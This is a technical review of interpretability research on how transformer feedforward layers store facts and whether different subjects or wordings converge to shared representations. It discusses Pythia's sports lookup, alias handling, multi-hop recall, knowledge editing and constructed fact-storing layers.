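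This neuron partly amplifies a baseball signal that is already present, rather than bringing those names closer together by removing what distinguishes them. The evidence is that its input and output weights have a cosine of 0.456, whereas most of the neurons measured in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* have output weights that oppose their input weights. The neuron also does more than amplify, since it still identified baseball players with an AUROC of 0.83 after the researchers removed the sport-related directions and its own output direction from its input weights. It responds to unrelated text too, such as the word "External" in "External Links", so "baseball neuron" describes only its behaviour on athletes.

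The researchers tested whether this neuron looks up individual players or strengthens a signal common to all of them. They removed the part of each athlete's activation that lay in the span of the other athletes' activations, then applied the neuron to what remained. It still picked out baseball players with an AUROC of about 0.60. They first took this as a sign of lookup but later decided it was ambiguous. If each activation is a common baseball direction plus noise, the other players' noisy activations may not fully span that direction, so some of the common signal could survive the removal.

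### How much of the text the early layers use

The lookup hardly depends on the text before the name. The model still represents the sport almost as clearly when given only a start token and the athlete's name. Nanda and colleagues describe the result as a multi-token embedding, a vector that represents the whole name much as an ordinary embedding represents one token.

To test whether early layers specialise in nearby text more generally, the team at Google DeepMind ran Pythia on passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, and again on only the last few tokens of each passage. They subtracted the average activation, then measured the cosine similarity between the final token's activations in the two runs. With five tokens of context, the similarity was high in the early layers and fell gradually until about layer 10. But even after layer 0 it was often below 0.95, and it was much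 lower for punctuation than for ordinary word fragments.

The early layers therefore specialise only partly in local text. Keeping five tokens gave much higher similarity than keeping just the last one, so the result doesn't simply reflect how much of an activation comes from the current token.

Two passages with the same last five words have similar activations in the early layers mainly because attention has not yet brought in much information from earlier words. The feedforward layers can't remove a difference that isn't in their input, so high similarity between the full and shortened passages isn't evidence of merging.

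### What is there to explain in a lookup table?

Nanda and colleagues gave up on a full explanation after the equivalent of six to seven months of full-time work. They came to think there might be little to find. A model that forms plurals can use the rule of adding an "s", and researchers can look for that rule inside the network. But knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball barely helps predict what George Brett plays, so the model has to store the two facts separately.

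*Fact Finding* distinguishes features that identify a single example, such as "is Michael Jordan", from broader features that many examples share, such as "first name is George". In a pure memorisation task, by definition, no broad feature available beforehand helps to predict the answer. According to Google DeepMind, the intermediate steps can then only be mixtures of individual examples. One could describe a neuron completely by listing its response to every athlete, say 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, and describe the network as a sum of such lists. This description would be accurate but would only restate the lookup table in another form.

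The argument is convincing for random labels, but less so for real athletes. The probe's 50 percent accuracy on summed tokens shows that names carry some information about sport. Facts about one person are also related, since anyone who plays for an NBA team plays basketball, and a model could store such facts together more efficiently. The researchers acknowledge both kinds of regularity, which they call rules of thumb, but expect part of the mechanism to be uninterpretable wherever the model has to memorise exceptions. They studied only 1,500 facts in a set of layers with about 50,000 neurons, so many mechanisms could fit what they saw.

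Experiments on small networks that mapped pairs of integers to random labels didn't reveal clearer structure. According to a commenter who corresponded with the researchers, they left the details out of the posts because the results were all negative. For practical purposes, the researchers recommend treating the lookup as a black box and studying what the multi-token embedding represents and how later layers use it.

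Researchers can still test for merging under that recommendation, because they can measure whether two activations get closer together without knowing what any neuron means.

### Later work on the circuit

Nanda wrote in a later review of the project that he still trusted the circuit analysis but had seen little work build on it. The closest match comes from Transformer Circuits Thread, where researchers used sparse autoencoders to find attention heads that turn a basketball feature into words like "NBA". The same heads turn a baseball feature into baseball words and a tennis feature into tennis words, much like the head in layer 16 of Pythia. This supports the account of how a model reads out the sport once it is present, but it doesn't test how the feedforward layers add it.

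AutoCircuit's *sports players official* provides the circuit as reusable code, but only for a version of the same Pythia model. Goodfire's *Understanding memorization via loss curvature* looks for directions in a model's weights where a change affects the loss on very few examples. These directions tend to hold memorised content, while changes to shared mechanisms affect many examples. This method could help locate lookup tables in newer models without explaining each neuron, but it doesn't measure whether different names converge. No one seems to have replicated the lookup stage in a newer model yet.

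### What happens to the rest of each athlete

The sport probe works on athletes who weren't in its training data, so the model does send many names to a common direction for each sport. But the probe's probabilities for three sports depend only on the two differences between their scores, so it uses only two independent directions of Pythia's 2,560-dimensional activations. Two basketball players can therefore get identical probabilities while their activations differ in any of the other 2,558.

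Several results suggest that much of this difference survives. *Fact Finding* reports that features such as "first name is George" persist through the five layers because the residual stream carries them along. The model also recalled the year Michael Jordan entered the draft, which it could hardly do if his activation had become identical to every other basketball player's. And in the test with the baseball neuron, the other athletes' activations could not fully account for any one athlete's activation. None of these results shows how large the remaining differences are or whether they shrink from layer 2 to layer 6.

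The reduced model would be a good place to measure this. Let $h_{in}(a)$ be the summed tokens for athlete $a$, let $h_{out}(a)$ be the activation after layer 6, and let $Q$ remove the directions that the sport probe reads. For two athletes $a$ and $b$, one could compute

$$\rho(a, b) = \frac{\lVert Q\,(h_{out}(a) - h_{out}(b)) \rVert}{\lVert Q\,(h_{in}(a) - h_{in}(b)) \rVert}$$

A value below 1 would mean that the two athletes have moved closer in everything except their sport. In the nine-entry model, the value for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan is 1.22, so they move apart. In Pythia, a fair test would compare same-sport pairs with different-sport pairs that start out equally far apart, and would correct for the general growth of activations. If the same-sport pairs had clearly lower values, the feedforward layers would be bringing them closer in addition to giving them a common attribute,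 since the reduced model has no attention after layer 1 that could do so.

Even a small remaining difference might be useful to later layers. One could test this in the full model by swapping the part of the activation outside the sport directions between two basketball players. If the model then gave one player's draft year when asked about the other, it would still be using the information that distinguishes them.

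## Different wordings of one subject, and similar names for different subjects

In the Einstein example, the text refers to one person by name, alias or a description such as "the German physicist with the wacky hair", whereas Pythia's athletes were different people who shared an answer. A model might form a single representation of Einstein from all of these wordings, or it might process each one separately and only arrive at the same next word. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a model has to recognise one word from different tokens.

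### How models reassemble split words

Tokenizers cut rarer words into pieces, so a model may receive "unhappiness" as "un", "h" and "appiness". *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) took words that normally form one token and split them, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At layer 15, in the middle of Llama-2 7B, the activation at the last piece matched the original word's input embedding best of all input embeddings in more than 80 percent of cases. When the words had typos instead of splits, about 40 percent matched the correct spelling.

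Many words have no token of their own. For these, the researchers copied the activation of the word's last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. The model wrote out the full word 64 percent of the time with activations from layers 5 to 7. For 22.6 percent of the words, it failed to do so with activations from any layer.

Attention seems to collect the pieces of a word, and the feedforward layers seem to recognise the whole word. The last piece attends strongly to the earlier ones in the first two or three layers and much less after that. The whole word appears in feedforward outputs a few layers before it appears in the activation. When Kaplan and colleagues removed the feedforward outputs that matched the whole word, in about 5 percent of layers, the share of words they could read from the activation fell from 85 to 18 percent. Removing random feedforward outputs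 had almost no effect.

Part of that drop is built into the test, because the researchers removed exactly the vectors that point to the word and then checked whether the activation still pointed to it. Their test with capital cities avoids this problem:

| Country name in the prompt | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| One token | 95% |
| Split in two | 88% |
| Split, with random feedforward outputs removed | 74% |
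| Split, with outputs matching the country removed | 41% |

The feedforward layers therefore help the model link a split name to the right country. The split and unsplit names may still have dissimilar activations, because two activations can match the same word's embedding best and yet be far apart. Kaplan and colleagues compared activations with embeddings, but testing the conjecture requires comparing the activations for "cats" with those for "ca" plus "ts".

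### What happens to the pieces

For two spellings to merge, the layers would also have to remove the traces of the original tokens. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) report what looks like such removal. They trained linear probes on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B to identify the token at an activation's own position and the tokens just before it. At the last token of a known name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, even for identifying "Wars" itself. The last tokens of multi-token words showed the same drop, but other tokens didn't.

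The researchers call this token erasure, but the probes show only that the information is no longer in its usual form. Kaplan and colleagues recovered most multi-token words from a single activation in the same model at similar depths. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, also regenerate full names from activations, including names not seen during training. The early layers therefore seem to replace a code for separate tokens with a code for the whole name. They can do this without bringing any activations closer together, just as the opposed neurons do when they erase a difference from one entry and write it into another.

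Erasure is also an unreliable sign that a model treats a phrase as a unit. When Feucht and colleagues used it to pick out units in Wikipedia text, 44.9 percent of the sequences they found for Llama-2 were multi-token words or names, compared with about 5 percent for Llama-3. The method also missed more than 98 percent of the multi-token words. The study doesn't separate attention from the feedforward layers, so it can't show which of them causes the erasure.

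### Aliases and paraphrases

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) provides the most direct test of whether mentions of the same entity group together, apart from mentions of other entities, using cluster analysis on the activations of five models. One score, similar to precision, falls when different entities share a cluster, and another, similar to recall, falls when one entity's mentions are split across clusters. The scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.9, so the models grouped mentions fairly well but far from perfectly.

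Clusters depend on relative distances, so they don't show that the layers brought the mentions closer together. Mentions such as "Einstein" and "Albert Einstein" also share a word, so they could have been grouped from the start. The study found that a small number of directions in the early layers carry the information about entities. Two mentions can match in those directions and differ in all the others, just as two basketball players can match in the direction that represents their sport.

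Behavioural tests suggest that language models don't treat the names of one subject as fully interchangeable. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) changed only the subject's name in factual questions, using other names that redirect to the same Wikipedia article. In every class of model, some answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Alternative names and abbreviations caused more changes than smaller differences in wording. Models answered some questions correctly with another name but not with the article's title. If all the names led to one representation before the model looked up the fact, it should usually be right with all of them or wrong with all of them. Ambiguity could explain some exceptions, since "JFK" can mean a president or an airport.

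*LMEnt* (2025) distinguishes training passages that refer to a person by name, such as "Donald Trump", from those that use a description, such as "the 47th president", or a pronoun. Its results suggest that the form of reference affects which facts a model learns, and may help explain why models forget some facts that occur often. The effect would probably be smaller if models converted every mention of a person into the same representation during training.

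Differences in wording may matter less in deeper layers. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) studied how instructions such as "What emotion does this text express?" change a model's activations, and whether paraphrases have the same effect. In a language model and a vision-language model, early layers were the most sensitive to exact wording. Because the paper tested paraphrased instructions, the result may not apply to different names for a person.

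### Descriptions that stand for a name

A description often shares no words with the subject's name, so the model has to link the two using facts it has learned. Researchers mostly study this with two-step questions. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder before it can use what it has learned about his mother.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for both steps in Llama-2 models, using 45,595 such prompts. They converted the activation at the end of the description into token probabilities and checked the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". In about 70 percent of cases, it was higher with the right song than with a song by someone else, compared with 50 percent by chance. They then changed the activation to raise the probability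 further. In 60 percent of cases, this brought the model's answer closer to the one it gives when the prompt names Stevie Wonder directly. Both steps worked in about 40 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent by chance. Any increase counted, however small, so these averages are fairly weak evidence that the model forms a clear representation of the singer.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) took the model's activation at the end of a description such as "the performer of Imagine", copied it into another prompt and let the model describe what it represents. They counted the description as resolved if the model produced "John Lennon". To exclude shortcuts, they left out questions that the model could answer without the song title or without the word "performer".

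| Model | Layers | Resolved, when the final answer was right | Average layer where this first worked | Resolved, when the final answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56% | 8.9 | 41% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49% | 7.7 | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46% | 8.9 | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63% | 27.1 | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% | 5.4 | 78% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% | 5.0 | 61% |

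The last column covers questions that the models got wrong even though they could recall each fact separately. Biran and colleagues think the models often resolve these descriptions too late, after the layers that could look up the second fact have run. Copying an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one produced the right answer in up to 66 percent of the failures. That figure uses the best pair of layers for each question, chosen after seeing the results.

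The percentages in the table are probably inflated too. The researchers copied each activation into every layer of the second run and sampled three descriptions each time. In a 32-layer model, this gives about 100 attempts per activation, and only one had to succeed. The second run might also add information that the activation lacked, since a model that receives only a representation of the song could still retrieve the performer's name.

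Even when the model has worked out who a description refers to, the description's activation may be very different from that of the person's name. The last word of "the performer of Imagine" is "Imagine", so the model has to represent the song there as well as John Lennon. The result shows that the layers add information about Lennon at that position, but not that they remove the information about the song.

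A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could answer "the United States" without working out the year, because it has probably seen her name and that country together many times. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) estimate that 85 percent of the questions in an earlier dataset allow such shortcuts. They built a new dataset in which the person and the answer never appear together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. On questions for which the model knew both facts needed, the best models answered over 80 percent correctly when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 6 percent when it was a year.

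The result for countries is based on only 166 of the dataset's 7,232 questions. Still, the difference is large, and the researchers also found the intermediate step in the models' activations more often for the kinds of question that the models answered well. Models did much better when they could write out this step, so they store the facts but often fail to combine them internally.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives the best causal example. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Using a more interpretable stand-in for the feedforward layers, the researchers found a group of features that represent Texas. When they suppressed these features and switched on the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The state representation computed from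 one city can therefore replace the one computed from another, even though the prompt still mentions Dallas. For this to work, the later layers need the state to be represented in the same form for both prompts, but the overall activations don't have to be similar.

A direct path from Dallas to Austin also contributes to the answer. The researchers chose the example because their method worked on it, and they say the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

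The Einstein prompts need only the first of the two steps, because the name is the answer. Biran and colleagues checked that the models could complete "The performer of Imagine is" with "John Lennon", but only to select questions. They then analysed the two-step versions. *Before the Word* (2026) points out that research on relational chains doesn't cover how a model retrieves a name from a functional description.

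### When the next word explains the similarity

The Einstein prompts are a poor test of convergence because both stop just before his name. They are about the same person, but they also have the same next token, so their activations could become similar near the last layer only because the model has to predict "Albert" in both cases.

Training encourages this kind of similarity. Let $W$ be the matrix that turns the last activation $h$ into logits, $p$ the predicted probabilities, and $y$ a vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The gradient of the loss with respect to $h$ is

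$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = W^\top (p - y)$$

If training could adjust the activations directly, each step would move $h$ towards the output weights of the correct token. For example, suppose a vocabulary has two tokens with the logits $h_1$ and $-h_1$, and the first token is correct for two prompts with the activations (0, 3) and (1, −3). A step of size 1 changes the activations to (1, 3) and (1.24, −3). The first entries are now 0.24 apart instead of 1, but the second entries are still 6 apart because the logits don't depend on them.

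Researchers call the strong form of this clustering neural collapse, where a classifier's last-layer activations for all examples of a class gather around one point. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) studies this in language models, where the classes are the possible next tokens. Clustering at the last layer is at most partial in practice, since even the prompts that all continue with "dog" had clearly different final activations in the search for collisions.

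To distinguish a shared representation of Einstein from clustering by next token, an experiment has to vary the person and the next token independently:

| Pair of prompts | Same subject | Same next token |
|---|---|---|
| "Albert Einstein was born in the city of" and "The man who set out general relativity was born in the city of" | Yes | Yes |
| "Albert Einstein was born in the city of" and "The man who set out general relativity had a sister named" | Yes | No |
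| "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Pantheon is in the city of" | No | Yes |

If the model forms a shared representation of Einstein, the second pair should be closer in the middle layers than similar pairs about two different people. If only the next token matters, the third pair, but not the second, should become close near the end of the network.

The activation at the end of the name or description is even more useful. It can't depend on the question, which comes later in the text, and the next word is often something like "was", whoever the person is. If the activations at this position group by person, the next word can't be the reason. Researchers could then replace the activation after the name with the one after the description and ask about Einstein's birthplace, sister and work. If the model still answered them all correctly, the two activations would be interchangeable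 for those questions, even if they weren't close together.

Translation is another way to change the next token while keeping the concept fixed. *Before the Word* cites earlier work that patched activations between translation prompts and concluded that models can represent a concept separately from the output language.

### Edits that miss other wordings

Changing a fact inside a model should also reveal whether different wordings share a representation. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) describes such a test for an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The edited model should also name that sibling when asked about "Prince Roger Nelson" or "the founder of Paisley Park Records". *UniEdit* (2025) tests aliases separately from rephrased sentences, which matters because a rephrased sentence can still contain the same name.

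An edit can fail when the prompt is rephrased. *ALOE* (2026) compared several editors over long series of edits to Llama and Qwen models. One of them, GRACE, stores its edits outside the model's weights and applies one when the current activation is close enough to a stored activation. Almost no rephrased prompts triggered its edits, so their activations must have been too far from the stored ones, although this result depends on how close GRACE requires them to be. Most of the editors that change the weights lost even the original edits in these long series, so their failures on rephrased prompts are less informative.

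These failures depend partly on the choice of editor, which suggests that the model's representations aren't the only cause. *SAKE* (2025) edits facts by steering activations instead of changing weights, and it handled aliases better than the weight editors. Training a weight editor on several related prompts at once made it perform worse than ROME.

The wordings might also converge after the edited layer. Llama 2 7B resolves descriptions at around layer 9 on average, so an edit at layer 5 that responds to "John Lennon" would miss "the performer of Imagine", which the model usually hasn't yet linked to Lennon. A missed edit is therefore good evidence that two wordings have different activations at the edited layer, but not that they stay different in later layers.

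Edits can also affect subjects they weren't meant to change. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that a single edit can damage the model's answers about a neighbouring subject, such as the Louvre, if the edited subject also appears in the prompt. Because the damage depends on the edited subject being present, and the paper's title attributes it to "over-attention", the cause is probably attention carrying the edited answer to a position where it doesn't belong, rather than the model having merged the two subjects.

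### Names that are almost right

*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested three recent models on slightly altered names of public figures and on invented names:

| Model | Took the altered name for the real person | Claimed to know an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 66.0% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.2% | 14.5% |

The models rarely claimed to know invented names, so most of these mistakes must come from the similarity to a famous name. Correcting the name is often useful, since someone who writes "Albert Enstein" almost certainly means Einstein. But a model that corrects every such name will attribute Einstein's biography to a real person called Enstein.

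The typo experiment with Llama-2 suggests how this could happen, since the feedforward layers helped turn a misspelt word into the correct one. However, the test with altered names measured only the models' answers, and a model may represent the unfamiliar name separately but still answer as if the user had made a typo. To tell these cases apart, researchers could measure whether the activation for "Enstein" moves closer to the one for "Einstein" from layer to layer, and compare the result with the same measurement for two equally similar names that are both unknown.

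### Hallucination as falling into a basin

Two papers from 2026 attribute hallucinations, in which a model makes up false information, to falling into an attractor basin. In one, the activation moves through the network's layers, while in the other, the model moves from one generated token to the next.

Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, use layers. For each layer, they average the activations from 1,000 uninformative prompts, such as "Hello", and define a basin as all activations within a distance $r$ of this average. They assume that each layer in a block multiplies the distance to the average by at most some $\alpha$ below 1. An activation that enters the basin then stays in it, and after $k$ layers its distance is at most

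$$\alpha^k r$$

The proof is simple, but it assumes the contraction that the 2024 comment only conjectured. The paper also requires all activations in a basin to give identical predictions regardless of the prompt. If transformers are injective, this can be true only approximately.

Pushing activations towards a basin reportedly makes hallucinations more likely. But moving an activation towards an average also weakens what it represents about the prompt, which could cause mistakes even if there were no basin. The centre of the basin represents an uninformative prompt, so the theory describes a model that loses information about the question. It doesn't explain why a model would confuse an unfamiliar name with one particular celebrity.

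Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, studies generated tokens. He gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 61 prompts and sampled 20 answers to each. For 27 of them, the model gave at least two correct and two hallucinated answers. He then copied single activations between correct and hallucinated runs of the same prompt. At the most effective layers, an activation from a hallucinated run made a correct answer wrong in 87.5 percent of trials, while one from a correct run corrected a hallucinated answer in 33.3 percent. He concludes that hallucination is a basin that the model enters more easily than it leaves.

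The difference may arise simply because the disturbance makes the model start again. When Akarlar sampled new answers without changing anything, only 10.4 percent were correct, so starting again would by itself spoil most correct answers and repair few wrong ones. His control experiments cover only the repairs, so they can't rule this out.

He also finds that repairs need a longer intervention. Changing one step at layer 20 worked in 12.5 percent of trials, while changing four steps worked in 33.3 percent. But these figures are uncertain because each test had only 24 trials. In two other parts of the paper, changing one step at the same layer worked in 29.2 and 33.3 percent of trials.

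The runs separate at the first generated token, which we would expect with or without basins. Until then, they have the same prompt and identical activations in every layer. Once the model samples different tokens, their inputs differ, and each new token can push them further apart. So even if Akarlar is right about how answers develop, we can't tell from his experiment whether the feedforward layers pull the activations of different prompts together.

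## Feedforward layers built or trained to store facts

Feedforward layers in a trained language model do much more than store facts, so it is hard to tell what storing facts requires of them. Several researchers have therefore built or trained layers whose only task is to return the right answer for each subject. Such a layer must produce similar outputs for subjects that share an answer, but it doesn't have to bring the subjects' own activations closer together.

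### A memory made of value-key products

Give each subject $x$ a key $e_x$, a vector of length 1 with $d$ entries, and each answer $y$ a value $u_y$ of the same kind. (As in ROME, a key here stands for a whole subject and not for the input weights of one neuron.) The simplest associative memory is a matrix that adds up one product for each fact:

$$W = \sum_z u_{f(z)}\, e_z^\top$$

where $f(z)$ is the right answer for subject $z$. Looking up $x$ gives

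$$W e_x = u_{f(x)} + \sum_{z \neq x} (e_z \cdot e_x)\, u_{f(z)}$$

The first term is the right answer. Every other stored fact also contributes its answer, scaled by how much its key overlaps with the key of $x$. If the keys were all perpendicular, these unwanted terms would vanish, but then the memory could hold at most $d$ facts.

Keys in random directions allow many more. Two of them typically overlap by only $1/\sqrt{d}$, and since the unwanted answers also point in random directions, they partly cancel. Some error does no harm, because the model only has to pick the answer whose value fits the output best. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, calculated how the right answer's lead over a given wrong answer varies. For $N$ facts with different answers, the lead is 1 on average, with a variance of

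$$\frac{2}{d} + \frac{1}{d^2} + \frac{2(N-2)}{d^2}$$

With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 facts, the standard deviation is 0.15, so the right answer nearly always scores highest. With 100,000 facts, the standard deviation is 0.45, and about 1,300 wrong answers would score higher than the right one, by a normal approximation. The number of facts the matrix can hold therefore grows roughly with $d^2$, the number of parameters in the matrix.

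A feedforward layer can suppress the unwanted terms much further. Nichani and colleagues give the neurons random input weights and calculate the output weights from the facts. With enough neurons, the layer computes approximately

$$F(e_x) \approx \sum_z (e_z \cdot e_x)^k\, u_{f(z)}$$

for some power $k$. A key's overlap with itself is 1 and stays 1, while an overlap of 0.03 with another key shrinks to about 0.00003 if $k$ is 3. No neuron in this design belongs to a particular fact, since each one contributes to all of them.

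The power also makes the answer robust to noise. Suppose noise rotates the input until its cosine with the right key is 0.9. For $k = 3$, the right answer still has a strength of 0.73, and the others stay close to zero. If the input lies between two stored keys, with cosines of 0.8 and 0.6, the closer key's answer is 1.3 times as strong as the other without the power and 2.4 times as strong with it.

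So a feedforward layer can produce nearly the same answer for many noisy versions of one key. This resembles the noise removal in the conjecture, but the construction does not subtract the noise from the activation.

### The cost of shared answers

Recording which of $M$ possible answers belongs to each of $N$ subjects takes $N \log_2 M$ bits if the facts follow no pattern. Assigning one of three sports to each of 1,000 athletes takes about 1,585 bits, while assigning one of 1,000 possible values to each takes about 9,966. Shared answers therefore need less than a sixth of the storage. (The five feedforward layers that look up athletes in Pythia have about 260 million parameters, so this task alone would hardly have forced the model to economise.)

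The simple matrix handles shared answers badly all the same. With three sports, about 333 keys have the same value, so their overlaps with the key of $x$ all add to one score. In 1,000 dimensions, each sport's score then has a random error of about

$$\sqrt{333/1000} \approx 0.58$$

By a normal approximation, the matrix would get about 18 percent of the athletes wrong. With 1,000 different answers, it would make almost no mistakes.

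A better matrix would help only up to a point, because each sport's score is a weighted sum of the key's 1,000 entries. The three scores therefore depend on only 3,000 numbers, however many parameters the matrix has. Nichani and colleagues note that the capacity of a linear memory can fall from around $d^2$ facts to around $d$ when subjects share answers.

The nonlinear layer avoids this problem because cubing the overlaps reduces the error from 0.58 to about 0.002. When Nichani and colleagues trained ReLU layers to map random keys to 32 shared answers, the number of keys the layers could store grew in proportion to the number of parameters. When every key had its own answer, the number of parameters had to grow slightly faster than the number of facts, as the bit count suggests.

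This is a good reason for feedforward layers to take part in many-to-one recall, as they do in Pythia.

### Moving facts between attention and feedforward weights

A whole transformer can store facts in different places. In another task from the same study, each prompt contains one subject and one relation among irrelevant tokens, and a one-layer transformer has to give the answer. Nichani and colleagues constructed two solutions. In both, attention's QK circuits select the subject and relation and filter out the other tokens.

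In the first solution, the OV circuits also store the facts. They turn "France" into the sum of all answers about France, such as Paris and the name of the president, and "capital" into the sum of all capitals. Only Paris appears in both sums, so it gets the highest score, similar to how contributions add up in Pythia. In the second solution, attention passes on the sum of the two tokens' vectors, and a feedforward layer looks up the answer for that sum. The number of facts either solution can store grows almost linearly with the number of parameters.

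Trained models could also store facts in either attention or the feedforward layer. They learned a number of facts proportional to their total parameter count, and on a fixed set of facts, their accuracy stayed near 100 percent as the researchers moved parameters from the feedforward layer to attention. Attention needed only enough parameters to pick out the relevant tokens. With 32 subjects and only eight possible answers per relation, many subjects shared an answer, so many-to-one recall doesn't strictly require a feedforward layer.

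A model can also make the same prediction for different subjects early in training and learn to distinguish them later. Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified model with only attention goes through a stage where its prediction depends on the relation alone, provided there are many more subjects than relations. At this stage, if asked for the capital of France, the model would spread its probability over all the capitals, as it would for any other country. With further training, the model learns to use the subject as well.

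### A layer constructed from equations

The construction in Nichani and colleagues' proof needs many more parameters than the bit count requires. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that reaches the theoretical minimum number of parameters, up to a constant factor, if the values are well spread out.

It first gives each answer a short code by using a random projection to shrink the answer's vector to a few numbers. The code's length only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of answers. The first part of the layer, the encoder, maps each subject's key to the code of its answer. A final matrix, the decoder, expands the code into a vector that fits the right answer better than any other.

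The encoder is a gated layer. In a small example, the input has one entry for each of 100 name tokens, and a full name is represented by 1 in the first name's entry and −1 in the surname's. Each of 100 neurons has a gate that opens only if its own entry is positive. "Michael Jordan" therefore opens only the Michael neuron's gate, and that neuron's output is set by its stored weight for Jordan. Each neuron in effect stores the answers for one first name, so together the 100 neurons can return any chosen number for each of the 9,900 possible full names. The layer needs several such groups of neurons to produce a code with several numbers.

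Real keys aren't this tidy, so Dugan and colleagues choose the gates at random. Requiring every key to produce its code then gives a system of linear equations for the remaining weights. For almost any set of keys, the system has a solution if each number in the code has at least as many weights as there are keys.

In tests, this layer needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the earlier construction, but about 20 times more than a layer trained by gradient descent. Training the encoder and decoder separately narrowed the gap with the trained layer to about four times. The constructed and trained layers scaled in the same way as the number of facts grew, and a single measure of the separation between answer vectors predicted the size both needed. These results don't show that trained layers use short codes internally, because two different mechanisms could easily follow the same scaling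 law, especially one so close to the theoretical limit.

Because the encoder produces each code exactly, two subjects with the same answer get identical layer outputs. Without the residual stream, their activations would merge completely. This doesn't conflict with the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, because the weights that solve the equations are of a special kind that random initialisation and gradient descent almost never reach.

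### Using the layer and replacing it

Dugan and colleagues tested whether a transformer can use a fact-storing layer by freezing one inside a one-layer transformer and training the rest of the model to answer prompts with a single key among junk tokens. When they replaced the layer with one that held different facts, the model gave the new answers more than 99 percent of the time. It would have kept giving the old answers if it had learned the facts in its attention weights.

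But this worked only after considerable changes to the model. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues fixed the value and output matrices of attention so that it could copy tokens but not store facts. They also gave the layer the same embeddings as the rest of the model, froze the normalisation before it, and removed the residual connections because information could otherwise bypass the layer. They expect that these constraints can be relaxed. So far, the experiment demonstrates recall only in the one setting where equal layer outputs would also mean equal activations.

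They also found that spreading the answer vectors further apart let a layer hold more facts, but the surrounding transformer then retrieved a smaller share of them. The layers that were hard for the transformer to use had a large Lipschitz constant, the greatest factor by which a layer can stretch a small change in its input. The researchers suspect that a large constant makes the rest of the model harder to train.

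A second swap used sentences about books and their authors. After the researchers replaced the feedforward layer with one that stored different authors, the model named the new authors with over 99 percent accuracy, and its loss on the other words rose by only about 3 percent. The researchers trained these layers by gradient descent instead of constructing them, and a separate component handled the ordinary words. When they changed a tenth of the facts, swapping the layer scored about twice as well as ROME and two related editing methods, but those methods were designed for large language models and may not suit a one-layer model.

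Attention can learn to use such a memory from few examples. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) froze a layer that stores triples of subject, relation and answer and returns the third when given the other two. They then trained attention on prompts like "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?", where the model first has to work out the relation. Eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy.

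This result also has a bearing on the commenter's complaint about attention. Adding up the vectors for Einstein, Germany, Newton and England loses track of who belongs to which country. Suppose attention gives the weight $p$ to both tokens of the first pair and $q$ to both tokens of the second. The layer squares what each neuron reads, so, leaving the other tokens aside, it gives the true relation a score of $4p^2 + 4q^2$. A relation that swaps the two countries gets $2(p+q)^2$. The true relation leads by

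$$4p^2 + 4q^2 - 2(p+q)^2 = 2(p-q)^2$$

With equal weights, the layer can't distinguish the two relations. With weights of 0.4 on each token of one pair and 0.1 on each token of the other, the true relation scores 0.68 and the other scores 0.50. Huang and colleagues proved that training finds weights that are equal within a pair and different between pairs. So even one number per token can carry useful information if the feedforward layer can decode it.

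### Answers in the subject's embedding

All these designs store the facts in weights that process the subject. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, store the facts in the subject's embedding instead. The embedding has one block of entries for each relation, and each block holds a code for the subject's answer. The feedforward layer only has to select the block for the relation being queried.

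In a simplified version, codes consist of zeros and ones, and $q$ is 1 for the relation in the question and 0 for all others. For each code entry $c$, a neuron computes

$$R\big(c - 2(1 - q)\big)$$

If France has the code (1, 0, 1) for its capital and (0, 1, 1) for its language, a question about the capital makes the first block output (1, 0, 1) and the second output zeros. The neurons contain no facts about any country, so the same ones work for every country.

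Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the embedding and the layer need to grow only with the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects. This is consistent with the limit on storage because every subject has its own embedding, so the facts take up about as much room as before but are stored in the embedding table.

They then trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects. Models with trainable embeddings could recall 16 relations perfectly with 128 dimensions, while models with embeddings frozen at random values needed 512. A linear readout could recover each answer almost perfectly from the trained embeddings, but did no better than chance on the frozen ones.

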